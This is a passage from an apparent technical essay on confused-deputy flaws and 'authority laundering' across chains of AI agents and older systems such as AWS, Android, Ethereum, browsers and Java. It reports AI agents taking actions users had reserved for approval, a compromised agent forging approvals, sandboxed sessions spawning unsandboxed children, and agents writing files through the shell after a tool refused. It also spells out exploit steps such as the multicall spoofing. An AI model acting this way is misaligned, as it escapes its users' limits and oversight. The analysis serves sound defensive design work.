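AWS can check that the external ID matches, but it cannot check whether Dana's company asked for anything. Its documentation describes the ID as a way for the caller to "assert the circumstances in which they are operating". The vendor has to make sure the assertion is true by generating the IDs, preventing customers from changing them and sending the right one every time.

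The vendor also has to catch customers' mistakes. If Dana's company forgets to add the condition, AWS will let Example Corp assume the role no matter what ID it sends, and Rex's attack works again. AWS recommends that vendors try to assume each new role without the correct ID and reject the role if that works. Datadog's *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024) suggests repeating the test on a schedule, since a customer may remove the condition later.

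Praetorian tested 90 vendors, most of which sold cloud security services, and found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. In another 15%, the ID on the vendor's web page appeared uneditable, but the server accepted a different one if the tester altered the request. Praetorian left out vendors that relied only on access keys, and its figures are from 2020, so they may not describe vendors today.

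Some vendors let customers edit the ID, because a large company with more than 50 AWS accounts may want to use one ID for all of them. Praetorian warns that an attacker who obtains the ID from a poorly protected account could reach the company's most valuable one. Other vendors refused to register an AWS account that another customer had already registered. This often blocked the attack, but a customer who left the vendor and forgot to delete the role could lose this protection.

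Large cloud providers have made similar mistakes. In *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022), Datadog's researchers report that they could use AWS's AppSync service to assume roles in other customers' accounts. AWS fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had used it against other customers. In February 2024, two instructors from the training organization SANS reported a confused deputy in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a service that scans customers' cloud accounts for security problems. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to Evans in *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong*. Hartman writes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that the flaw could have disclosed one customer's security findings to outsiders.

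AWS uses a related method when one of its services is the deputy. CloudTrail can write a customer's activity logs to a storage bucket in another account. If the bucket's policy trusts CloudTrail without further conditions, anybody who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write their logs there. CloudTrail therefore includes the account it is acting for in each request, and the bucket's owner can add a condition that accepts only requests made for certain accounts. The owner relies on AWS to report the account correctly, just as Example Corp's customers rely on Example Corp to send the right external ID.

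None of this helps if an attacker takes over the vendor's systems or the customer's account with the vendor, because, as Evans points out, the attacker can then get the correct external ID sent. The external ID also does not distinguish between people in the same company. If the finance agent were a vendor's product that served many companies, an external ID could stop another company's clerk from using the account of Dana's company. But the agent would send the same ID for Dana as for Omar, so her €5,000 refund would still go through.

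## How authority is laundered over several hops

The external ID works because Example Corp knows which customer it is working for. In a longer chain, the last program before the resource may never receive that information. Authority laundering is the loss, over one or more hops, of the information that a request came from someone not entitled to its effect. The term is descriptive, not standard, and researchers use other names for overlapping problems. Surapani and colleagues describe a "transitive delegation problem" in agent systems. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) covers a narrower case, in which someone approves one call and the record of that approval may not cover everything the call triggers.

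Every program in the chain can apply its own rule correctly, and Dana's €5,000 refund still goes through. *Path-based Access Control for Enterprise Networks* (2008) describes the same failure among web services, where the network as a whole does the wrong thing even though each service makes the right decision.

### What Dana can reach

An administrator can work out the worst case by drawing a graph. Each person, agent and resource is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the second accepts requests from the first. The administrator starts with Dana and follows the arrows until they lead nowhere new:

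1. The orchestrator accepts requests from clerks, so Dana can reach the orchestrator.
2. The finance agent accepts requests from the orchestrator, so she can reach the finance agent.
3. The payments service accepts payments of up to €10,000 from the finance agent, so she can cause those payments.

If *P*(*x*) is what *x* may do directly, and *x* → *y* means that *y* accepts requests from *x*, then the worst-case authority *A*(*x*) is:

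*A*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) ∪ the union of *A*(*y*) for every *y* with *x* → *y*

Dana and the orchestrator have no permissions at the payments service, so *A*(Dana) is simply what the finance agent may do there.

This calculation assumes that every agent does whatever it is asked. If some agents reliably enforce limits, the answer is smaller. A payment can't exceed the lowest limit on its route, but Dana can pick the route where that lowest limit is highest:

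largest payment = max over routes (min over the limits on that route)

Suppose the finance agent now recognises clerks' requests and caps them at €100. The company adds an invoice agent to pay suppliers. This agent has no account at the payments service, so it sends its requests to the finance agent. The finance agent pays them up to €5,000, because the company meant only the accounts department to use the invoice agent. Later, somebody connects the orchestrator to the invoice agent so managers can ask about unpaid bills.

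| Dana's route to the payments service | Limits on the route | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator → finance agent | €100 for clerks, €10,000 for the finance agent's account | €100 |
| Orchestrator → invoice agent → finance agent | €5,000 for the invoice agent, €10,000 for the finance agent's account | €5,000 |

Dana's authority has grown fifty-fold, although nobody changed her entitlement or gave the new agent an account. The finance agent applies both of its limits correctly, but on the second route it receives only the invoice agent's identity.

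Reviewing connections one at a time can easily miss authority laundered over several hops. An agent that accepts requests from 20 programs and can call 5 others adds 25 connections, but it creates up to 100 routes from the programs that call it to the programs it can call.

### Permission re-delegation on Android

Mobile phones had this problem well before language-model agents. Android gave each app its own permissions, which the user approved at installation, and let apps send each other messages. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) examines how an app that lacks a permission can get an app with that permission to act on its behalf.

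The researchers examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. Every Android app has a manifest, a file that lists the app's permissions and the parts of the app that other apps may call. The researchers counted an app as at risk if it had permissions and an unprotected public part that could run in the background. They found 320 such apps, or 37%, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

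An at-risk app might still be safe if its code checked who was calling. But the researchers looked at 50 randomly selected apps with public parts, and only one used such a check to protect one of those parts.

For the core apps, they wrote a tool that searched the code for paths from a public part to a protected function. They then tried to exploit the paths it found, and built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in 5 apps. None of the attacks gave the user any visible sign. In the Settings app, for example, the on-screen buttons sent an internal message to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off, but the app accepted the same message from any other app. The tool probably missed some vulnerabilities because it couldn't follow every kind of path.

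Felt and colleagues' defence, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions whenever it receives a message from a less privileged app. (IPC stands for inter-process communication.) If a requester *R* sends a message to a deputy *D*, the deputy's new permissions are:

*P*new(*D*) = *P*(*D*) ∩ *P*(*R*)

The deputy keeps only the permissions that it and its caller both have. If a game with no permissions sends a message to Settings, Settings can't switch the Wi-Fi while handling that message. The rule also works over several hops. If the game calls a second app and that app calls Settings, the second app has already lost its permissions, so Settings loses its own too. The defence stopped every attack the researchers built.

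IPC Inspection also made legitimate cooperation harder. An app called Beer Cloud identified beers through a separate barcode scanner, so it had no camera permission. Under IPC Inspection it would have needed one, even though it used the camera only through the scanner. The system also had to start a new copy of an app to handle a message from a less privileged one, so that the copy the user was working with kept its permissions. Of 20 randomly selected apps, 11 deliberately served other apps, relied on them, or both, and might have needed changes.

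For Dana, the rule would block both refunds, just as Tymshare's "switch hats" call would.

IPC Inspection doesn't reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply, because too many apps would stop working. A malicious reply can therefore still mislead a privileged app. Felt and colleagues considered such attacks uncommon, but they are a greater concern for language-model agents, because a tool's reply can contain a prompt injection.

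The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. Since Android 6.0 (2015), apps have had to request sensitive permissions while running. Since Android 12 (2021), developers have had to declare whether other apps may call a component that advertises itself to them. The second change makes developers less likely to expose a component by accident, but neither change limits a deputy's permissions to those of its requester. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* proposed linking messages so that the system could check the whole chain of calls.

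### Restrictions lost at a handoff

Android can at least tell which app sent a message. In a chain of agents, the request may also change as each agent rewrites the task for the next. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrator that summarizes a task, a sub-agent that receives only part of it, and a final tool call whose credential identifies the software running the agent, not the user. If Dana asks the orchestrator to "prepare a €5,000 refund for Omar to approve", the finance agent might receive "refund this customer €5,000", omitting Omar's approval.

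*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often agents overstep a user's restrictions when nobody is attacking them. In each of its 600 office tasks, the user asked for some work and reserved other actions for later approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool that could fax it. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, a network of agents without a supervisor in 0.7%, and a hierarchy, in which supervisors divided the work among other agents, in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed the requested work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for the networks, which is a practical reason to use them.

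The rate of unauthorized actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies didn't consistently lose the user's restriction more often, and at every depth more than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff. According to Xu and colleagues, the extra levels gave agents more chances to act on a request that had already lost its restriction. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

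The model used for the last hop made a large difference. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both supervised and did the work, the hierarchies took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. The hierarchies lost the restriction about as often in both setups, but a test using only Sol would not have revealed the problem.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) deliberately altered the handoffs without changing anyone's permissions. When the experimenters compressed instructions over several hops, the restriction stopped working as a restriction in 97.2% of cases, and the receiving agent took a forbidden action in 31.9%. When they passed the same information on directly, every restriction survived and no agent took a forbidden action.

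An intermediary can also change a request on purpose. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a test in which an agent with access to a shared signing key raised a reimbursement limit from €120 to €9,000, and the altered request passed the next agent's checks. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026), a compromised reviewer forged approvals, and the next agent acted on the forgery in every trial that had no independent check.

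### Sub-agents with more permissions than their parent

Dana's graph can change while the system is running, because many agents can create others. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model this as adding a new point to the graph and an arrow to it from its parent. The new agent *b* receives a role ρ(*b*), such as planning or retrieval, and τ(ρ(*b*)) is the set of resources that the role allows. Their condition for safe access is:

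Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*))

This condition limits the new agent to its role, but it doesn't compare the agent's permissions with its parent's. An orchestrator that cannot make payments could create a sub-agent whose finance role allows them. The sub-agent would satisfy the condition, and anyone who can instruct the orchestrator could then reach the payments service through the sub-agent.

A stricter rule would require Access(*b*) ⊆ Access(*a*), where *a* is the parent of *b*. No descendant could then do more than the agent at the top. But the orchestrator could no longer create a specialist with permissions it lacked. IPC Inspection has the same drawback.

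OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, had a flaw that the stricter rule would have prevented. A session confined to a sandbox could start a child session outside it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. GCVE's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) reports that version 2026.3.1 refuses such requests.

Giving a sub-agent its parent's permissions keeps it from gaining new ones but often leaves it with more than it needs. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. A sub-agent asked only to summarize a file may therefore also be able to delete it. The paper also found that limiting one path didn't protect the resource, as with Dana's two routes. When the file-editing tool refused to write to a file,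 an agent could still write to it through the command line.

### Small permissions that combine

A list of the permissions Dana can reach may understate her authority, because some are more powerful together. For example, the orchestrator might also be able to call a records agent, which updates customers' bank details. Dana needs the records agent to correct mistakes and the finance agent to issue refunds of up to €100. With both, she can replace a customer's bank details with her own and then collect the customer's refund.

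To find such cases, the administrator has to add rules to the graph, such as "anyone who can change bank details and cause refunds can pay themselves", and someone must think of each rule first. Thirty permissions make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, most of them harmless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the more general concern that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no single agent has and no principal approved.

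### Memory as a hop

Even a single agent can lose track of where a permission came from when it relies on its memory. If Dana remarks that a customer "should be good for €5,000", the agent might save this as a permission and act on it weeks later, when it can no longer see the original conversation.

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested this in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*. "Endogenous" means that the error arises inside the system, without an attacker. A writer model read an organisation's messages and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. An executor model saw only this memory and a new request, and decided what to do. A ledger hidden from both models held the correct permissions. The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks.

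In one purchasing case, an approver let a buyer spend up to $6,000 with a supplier on lunches and coffee, and later limited the permission to lunches. A business record with no authority to change permissions then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer added refreshments to the buyer's permission, and the executor placed a $6,000 order for them.

When the writer read the whole history at once, executors carried out only about 1% of the requests they should have refused. When the writer saw only its previous memory and the latest messages, the figure rose to 14.9% for free-text memories and 27.7% for structured records. In finance, the structured records permitted 45.4% of the forbidden requests.

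To check that the memory was the cause, the researchers reran requests that a faulty memory had wrongly permitted, this time using a corrected memory. Executors carried out 99.0% of these requests with the faulty memory, but only 1 of 390 with the corrected one. A more careful executor would have had little basis for refusing, because the memory was its only evidence about permissions.

The researchers also tested what happens when an agent reads its own log. After each request, they added to the history a line describing the executor's decision, and the writer updated the memory. A control group received the same number of updates, but with notices that contained no information about the agent's actions. After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records based only on the agent's log lines, compared with 4 based only on the control group's notices. In nearly all the failures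 caused by the log lines, the writer had mistaken an order, a refusal or a referral to somebody else for a grant of permission.

Unauthorized actions were only 2.7 percentage points more common than in the control group, but executors carried out permitted work 14.3 points less often. The drop was largest in cybersecurity, where they carried out 62.9% of legitimate requests, compared with 87.7% in the control group. The cybersecurity memories also held fewer genuine permissions, but the researchers haven't traced which log lines displaced them. Telling writers to record only permissions from authorized approvers cut the false records by 91% but didn't recover the lost work.

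Rebuilding the memory from the full history at regular intervals worked better in the main experiment, reducing unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, although the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The protection could wear off quickly. In one purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% when a rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. All of these tasks were synthetic, so the rates may differ in real organizations.

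### What a log can reconstruct

If the company discovers the €5,000 payment a month later, an investigator has to trace it backwards. Each log records the immediate caller, so the investigator must go from the payments service's log to the finance agent's, then the invoice agent's, then the orchestrator's, to reach Dana. One missing log breaks the trail. Matching entries by time also fails when requests overlap. If the finance agent handled three €5,000 requests in the same minute, each payment has three possible origins. A shared request number solves this, as long as every agent copies it into its calls and its log.

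The investigator also needs to know that the logs are genuine. Li and colleagues point out that coding agents write their own audit logs, whereas an operating system keeps its audit trail where the audited program can't change it. All three agents they tested accepted a false time from a tool. All three also accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a message from the user when resuming a session. An attacker who can edit the transcript could therefore make it look as if Dana had asked for something she hadn't.

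A list of calls shows who called whom, but not where a restriction disappeared. Xu and colleagues could locate these losses because they also kept the messages agents sent each other at handoffs. They used a language model to read these records, and it missed about one in six losses in a comparison with human reviewers.

An agent's memory needs its own log of sources and changes. Cerruti and colleagues could count the 171 false records because each structured record had to cite the messages it came from. A free-text memory that the agent overwrites leaves no such evidence unless someone saves the earlier versions.

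Even a complete and accurate log might not show any program breaking its rules. Dana asked for more than her limit, but the orchestrator, the invoice agent, the finance agent and the payments service all followed their instructions. The mistake was connecting the orchestrator to the invoice agent. An investigator would have to look for that change in the system's configuration history, if the company kept one.

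## Checking the originating principal instead

An investigator looking for Dana has to work back through four logs. The payments service could avoid this by asking who started the chain before it pays, and deciding on that person's permissions alone. With *o* as the originating principal, the rule becomes:

allow(*o*, *a*, *r*) if and only if (*o*, *a*, *r*) ∈ *P*

If the service can identify *o* reliably, authority laundering no longer works. Dana gains nothing by going through the invoice agent, because the service checks Dana's permissions on either route. But the service doesn't check the programs in between, so any of them can act with the originator's permissions.

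### A wallet that checks who started the transaction

Ethereum makes this check easy to write, because `tx.origin`, the account that started the transaction, stays the same at every call, unlike `msg.sender`. Suppose Mina keeps her Ether, Ethereum's own currency, in a wallet contract that pays out only in transactions she started. Its payment function, adapted from Solidity's *Security Considerations*, is short:

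```solidity
function transferTo(address payable dest, uint amount) public {
    require(tx.origin == owner);
    dest.transfer(amount);
}
```

Rex publishes a contract that promises a prize to anyone who calls it. It contains this function:

```solidity
function claimPrize() external {
    minasWallet.transferTo(rex, address(minasWallet).balance);
}
```

Mina calls `claimPrize`, and the two values change as follows.

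| Call | `msg.sender` | `tx.origin` |
|---|---|---|
| Mina calls `claimPrize` on Rex's contract | Mina | Mina |
| Rex's contract calls `transferTo` on Mina's wallet | Rex's contract | Mina |
| The wallet pays Rex | Mina's wallet | Mina |

In the second call, the wallet compares `tx.origin` with its owner. Both are Mina, so it sends Rex everything it holds. If it had compared `msg.sender` instead, it would have refused, because `msg.sender` is Rex's contract. In the Solidity manual's example, the owner triggers the attack by sending some Ether from her wallet to the attacker's contract, rather than by claiming a prize. The contract runs code when it receives the Ether and calls back into the wallet. The manual advises against ever using `tx.origin` for authorization.

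When Rex robbed Mina through the exchange, a requester used an intermediary's permission. Here Mina is the requester, and the intermediary uses hers.

### Trading bots and the price of a proper check

Programmers have known about this attack since at least 2016 and still write the faulty check. In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) searched 65.8 million transactions sent to trading bots, which are contracts that hold their owners' tokens and trade them automatically. They found 104 attacks on 36 bots between July 2021 and April 2025, all of which got past a `tx.origin` check. Losses totaled about $2.76 million. Only three of the attacks were already public. The researchers searched for a narrow pattern, so they probably missed others.

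In 101 of these attacks, the attacker used a token to lure the bot. In July 2024, for example, an attacker created a token called Destroyer Inu and got a bot to trade it. The bot's owner had started the transaction, so when the attacker's code called the bot, the bot accepted the call and transferred 22 Ether, then worth $51,056. Bot owners learned to look for unusual tokens, so a later attacker used a refund instead. Some services that advertise trading opportunities require the bot to pay part of its profit as a refund to an address chosen by whoever supplied the opportunity. The attacker put a contract at that address, and the contract called the bot as soon as the refund arrived.

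The bots' programmers checked the origin because it used less gas, Ethereum's measure of computing fees. A bot that trades on the exchange Uniswap has to accept a call back from the trading pool to collect payment, and there are many pools, so the programmer can't write one permitted caller into the code. The bot can calculate a genuine pool's address, but this uses 449 units of gas each time. Yang and colleagues estimate that 10,000 trades a month would use about 4.5 million gas with the proper check and 80,000 with the `tx.origin` check.

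### Requests that another website wrote

Web browsers had the same problem before Ethereum existed. When Omar logs in to his bank, the bank's website gives his browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with later requests so the site can recognise him. Rex can make a page containing a hidden form addressed to the bank, with his own account and an amount already filled in. If Omar visits that page after logging in, a script submits the form, the browser attaches Omar's cookie, and the bank receives what looks like an instruction from Omar.

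This attack is cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* classifies it as a confused deputy problem, with the browser as the user's deputy. Rex never learns the cookie and doesn't need to. The cookie is ambient authority because the browser attaches it to requests to the bank no matter which page they come from.

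*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes a reverse variant, in which the victim acts under the attacker's account. A dishonest merchant's page silently logs a customer in to PayPal as the merchant. The customer, believing the account is hers, adds a credit card, and PayPal attaches it to the merchant's account. PayPal has correctly identified the account behind the request, but the person using it is not the account's owner.

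The classic defence is for the bank to put a secret random value in each of its forms and reject any submission without it. Rex's page can't read the value, so it can't forge a valid form. But programmers have to remember to protect every form, and Barth and colleagues found that even careful sites often forgot the login page. They proposed that browsers instead send a header called Origin that names the site a request came from. An existing header, Referer, already carried this information, but it also gave the page's full address, so networks often removed it for privacy.

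Browsers now send the Origin header, and since 2023 all the major ones have also sent Sec-Fetch-Site, which indicates whether a request came from the site's own pages, from elsewhere or directly from the user. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a guide for web developers, recommends allowing requests that only read data and rejecting requests from other sites that change something, unless the developer has chosen to trust the site. The Go programming language's standard library (2025) includes this check.

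With any of these defences, the bank still needs the cookie to know whose account to debit. The header identifies who wrote the request, and the bank can rely on it because the browser sets it and Rex's page cannot change it.

### Forwarding the user's token

Inside a company, services often check the originator by passing the user's access token along with the request. The first service checks the token and sends it unchanged to the next, and so on down the chain. INNOQ's *Updating OWASP’s Microservice Security Cheat Sheet* (2025) explains that this is easy to set up because every service accepts the same token and nobody has to issue new ones. Each service can also verify for itself that the token is genuine.

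However, each service also receives everything it needs to act as the user. Suppose Omar's request passes through a search service on its way to the payments service. The search service only needs to read documents, but it holds a token that the payments service accepts. If the token leaks from there, whoever finds it may be able to use any internal service they can reach. Rex's contract could act as Mina only until her transaction ended, whereas the search service can keep using Omar's token until it expires. MCP forbids servers from passing tokens through like this.

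INNOQ describes one alternative, in which each service trades the token for a new one that an authorization server signs for a particular destination. The search service would then receive a token that the payments service rejects. Each exchange adds a network trip, and requests fail if the authorization server is down. The exchange also doesn't help with a service that needs to make payments, because a token that carries all of Omar's rights at the payments service can still be used to pay €10,000.

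### When an intermediary reports the originator

Ethereum itself supplies `tx.origin`, and a signature protects a forwarded token. Many systems have neither protection, and one service just passes the next a user's name or number. INNOQ warns that the receiving service must then take the name on trust. An attacker who gains control of one internal service can put Omar's name on any request. INNOQ argues that "internal" was never a security boundary, although developers often defend this design by saying that the service is internal.

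The resource can reasonably accept the claim that a request is for Omar only if it first checks which caller is making that claim. An originator check of this kind therefore includes an immediate-caller check.

Sandford, Siri and colleagues (2020), in *ERC-2771*, make both checks explicit. Their standard lets people use Ethereum contracts without holding Ether to pay the fees. The user signs a request, and a relay service pays to submit it to a contract called a forwarder. The forwarder verifies the signature and calls the destination contract, adding the user's address as the last 20 bytes of the call's data. The destination contract works out who is asking by this rule:

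- If `msg.sender` is a forwarder it trusts, the requester is the address in the last 20 bytes.
- Otherwise, the requester is `msg.sender`.

A malicious forwarder could put any address there and act as anyone. Sandford and colleagues therefore tell developers to be very careful about which forwarders they trust, and preferably to fix the list permanently, but this turned out not to be enough.

### How an honest forwarder let Rex become Mina

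Many contracts also have a function called `multicall`, which takes a list of calls and runs them one after another, to save the user from sending several transactions. It runs each one with `delegatecall`, an instruction that keeps the original `msg.sender`. Suppose a token contract has `multicall` and also follows ERC-2771. Rex can then take Mina's tokens:

1. Rex writes an instruction to transfer tokens to himself and adds Mina's address to the end of it.
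2. He puts this instruction in a list for `multicall`, signs the whole request as himself and has a relay submit it.
3. The forwarder verifies Rex's signature, adds Rex's address to the end of the whole request and calls the token contract.
4. `multicall` takes Rex's instruction out of the list and runs it. `msg.sender` is still the forwarder, but the data now consists only of the inner instruction, which ends with Mina's address.
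5. The token contract finds that `msg.sender` is a forwarder it trusts, reads the last 20 bytes and concludes that Mina is asking. It transfers her tokens to Rex.

The forwarder worked correctly, and the request contained Rex's true address. `multicall` discarded that address when unpacking the list, and the contract then read text Rex had written as if the forwarder had verified it.

OpenZeppelin (2023) made the flaw public on 8 December, after attacks had begun and it had warned the projects it could find. Its disclosure lists six thefts totalling 87.03 Ether and 17,394 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. Verichains' *Address Spoofing Attack* puts the damage at almost $1 million and the number of vulnerable contracts at more than 8,000, many built with a popular toolkit from the company thirdweb. OpenZeppelin's repair makes `multicall` add the real requester's address to each inner call,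 so that the last 20 bytes are again the address the forwarder supplied.

### Dana's refund and Omar's summary

Suppose the payments service now checks only the originator and always identifies that person correctly. It refuses both of Dana's refunds because she has no account there, so it stops the €5,000 refund for a reason unrelated to her €100 limit.

Omar asks a new agent, written by a dishonest author, to summarise last month's refunds. While preparing the summary, the agent instructs the payments service to pay the author €10,000. The service checks that Omar started the chain and is authorised to pay €10,000, then makes the payment.

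| Request | What the company wants | Immediate-caller check | Originator check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's €80 refund, through the finance agent | Pay | Pays | Refuses |
| Dana's €5,000 refund, through the finance agent | Refuse | Pays | Refuses |
| Omar's €80 refund, through the finance agent | Pay | Pays | Pays |
| €10,000 to the summarising agent's author, in Omar's name | Refuse | Refuses | Pays |

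The immediate-caller check gives the correct result in the last row because the summarising agent has no account of its own. The check would no longer protect against this case if the finance agent accepted requests from the summarising agent.

The danger of an originator check grows with the number of people who use a program. The authority of an intermediary *d* becomes:

*A*(*d*) = *P*(*d*) ∪ the union of *P*(*o*) for every *o* whose requests reach *d*

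If 50 managers with Omar's limit asked for summaries, the agent's author could collect €500,000 with one payment from each. Checking the originating principal passes authority forward along the chain to whoever receives a request, rather than back to whoever can send one, as an immediate-caller check does.

### Where the originator's identity still helps

Checking the immediate caller protects Omar from the programs he uses, but it exposes the company to anyone who can get the finance agent to act. If the system checks the originator instead, Dana can't get at the finance agent's €10,000, but Omar is exposed to every program that handles his requests. That risk is acceptable if he would trust all of those programs with everything the check allows, as most people do with a word processor that saves their files.

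The originator's identity is safer as a reason to refuse than as a reason to allow. If a payment already needs some other permission, also blocking payments started by a suspended employee gives a hostile agent no extra authority. Issuers of regulated assets want something similar. In *EIP‑7702 breaks on‑chain provenance needed for regulated assets*, a thread on an Ethereum developers' forum, one participant gives the example of Alice, who buys tokenised Tesla shares from a trading pool. The share contract's immediate caller is the pool, and only `tx.origin` shows that Alice authorised the trade. Another participant replies that the pool does own the shares, and that anyone can trace who paid into it without `tx.origin`.

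Even a rule that uses the originator only to refuse access must identify the originator correctly, and `tx.origin` is becoming less reliable for this. When a relay submits Alice's trade, `tx.origin` is the relay. Services called bundlers submit many people's operations in a single transaction. *EIP-7645* (Adkisson and Ulversøy, 2024) points out that if a contract grants a bundler any rights based on `tx.origin`, everyone whose operation the bundler submits can use them. It proposes making `tx.origin` return the same value as `msg.sender`, which would abolish the originator check, but the proposal has stalled.

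Some contracts kept other contracts out by requiring the immediate caller and the originating principal to be the same. This check assumed that ordinary accounts could not run code, which stopped being true on Ethereum in 2025. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues, reports 124 malicious contracts across seven blockchains in attacks that exploit such outdated assumptions.

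The payments service could also record the originator without using the name to decide whether to allow a payment. A log entry naming Omar would give no program any new power, and an investigator could trace the €10,000 payment to his request without searching through four logs. The entry would not record that he had asked only for a summary.

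## Checking every party in the chain

An immediate-caller check lets Dana borrow the finance agent's permissions, and an originator check lets a dishonest agent borrow Omar's. A resource can prevent both by requiring everyone in the chain to have permission. If *P*(*x*) is what *x* may do directly, the rule for a chain *o* → *d*₁ → … → *d*ₙ → *r* is:

allow if and only if (*a*, *r*) ∈ *P*(*o*) ∩ *P*(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*d*ₙ)

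Under this rule, Rex can't take Mina's tokens through the exchange, and his prize contract can't empty her wallet, because neither has permission to move her tokens. Adding a program to the chain can only reduce what the chain may do.

The drawback of checking every party is that many programs exist to do things their callers can't. Android's IPC Inspection ran into this problem, as did Java's designers in the 1990s, who added an exception to the rule.

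### How Java searched the stack

Web browsers of the time ran applets, small Java programs from the sites a user visited, alongside Java's own trusted libraries. An applet was not supposed to read the user's files, but the libraries had to, sometimes on an applet's behalf. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes the solution that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun all adopted.

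When one procedure calls another, the computer adds a frame to a list called the stack, and removes it when the call returns. The stack therefore shows every call still in progress. Java labelled each frame with a principal, such as the company that had signed the code. Before a dangerous operation, the system library ran this search:

```
check(target):
    for each frame, from newest to oldest:
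        if policy forbids this frame's code to use target: refuse
        if this frame has enabled target: allow
        if this frame has disabled target: refuse
    if no frame settled it: refuse (Netscape) or allow (Sun, Microsoft)
```

The second test is an exception that lets trusted code exempt its callers from the check. The code calls `enablePrivilege(target)`, which marks its frame if the policy allows the code itself to use the target. The search stops at the mark, so it never reaches the older frames. The mark disappears when the procedure returns.

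Suppose an applet calls a text library to draw a sentence, and the library needs a font file. The library enables its privilege for that file and calls the code that opens it. The search finds the library's mark and allows the access. If the applet instead calls the library to open the user's letters, and the library passes the request on without enabling a privilege, the search continues to the applet's frame and denies access.

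Hardy's compiler would have been safer under this scheme. It would have had to enable its permission for STAT by name, and opening any other file would have depended on the user's permissions too. If a programmer forgot to enable the permission, the compiler would lose some statistics but leave the billing records intact. The vouching code still has to be careful, because a library that enables its privilege for all files and then opens whichever one the applet names is also a confused deputy.

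### Code that has already returned

A frame disappears when its call returns, and so does the evidence that the code ever ran. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, give the example of a trusted library containing these two steps:

```
m(); File.Delete(s);
```

If an untrusted programmer wrote `m`, it might change `s`, the name of the file to delete, before returning. By the time the system checks the deletion, `m` has left the stack, so the search finds only trusted code and allows the deletion. The library's author can't easily guard against this, because the program may not determine which version of `m` to call until it runs.

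Abadi and Fournet proposed basing the decision on everything that had run. Their system keeps a set of current rights, *R*, and updates it whenever a piece of code *x* runs:

*R* ← *R* ∩ *S*(*x*)

Here *S*(*x*) is the fixed set of rights that the policy gives *x*, usually based on where the code came from. If `m` has no right to delete files, *R* loses that right when `m` runs, and the deletion fails no matter what `m` did. A library that has checked `s` can restore the right explicitly, but no code can restore more than its own fixed rights.

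The system can also read *R* from a variable without searching the stack. Abadi and Fournet report that programmers who worried about speed were replacing stack inspection with riskier operations. One of these, LinkDemand in Microsoft's counterpart to the Java runtime, checks only the immediate caller.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann call history-based checking safe but warn that it may stop authorized code from running. An untrusted procedure that only works out today's date removes the right to delete files, just as one that tampers with `s` does, because the check covers all code that has run, whether or not it affected anything. Abadi and Fournet had written parts of the mechanism but had not built it fully into Microsoft's runtime, so they could not say how often this would cause problems in practice.

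Checks on a chain of agents also fail to detect that a refund amount came from an email the orchestrator had already read.

Java's developers marked the Security Manager, the component that ran the stack search, for removal in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). They explained that few server applications had ever relied on it and that it took a lot of work to maintain.

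### A logic for "on behalf of"

Critics of stack inspection called it an accident of how Java happened to work. Wallach and Felten answered by translating it into a logic of access control that Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, among others, had developed in the early 1990s for networks of computers. The logic has a few basic forms:

- ***A* says *s*.** The principal *A* supports the statement *s*, which may still be false.
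- ***A* ⇒ *B***, read "*A* speaks for *B*". Whatever *A* says, others may treat *B* as saying too, so *A* has at least as much authority as *B*. If Dana belongs to the group of clerks, then Dana ⇒ Clerks.
- ***A* | *B* says *s***, read "*A* quoting *B*". This means that *A* says that *B* says *s*. It doesn't guarantee that *B* ever said it.

Ok(*T*) means that the system should allow access to the target *T*. For convenience, the logic treats each target as a principal that can allow access to itself, so if *T* says Ok(*T*), then Ok(*T*) holds.

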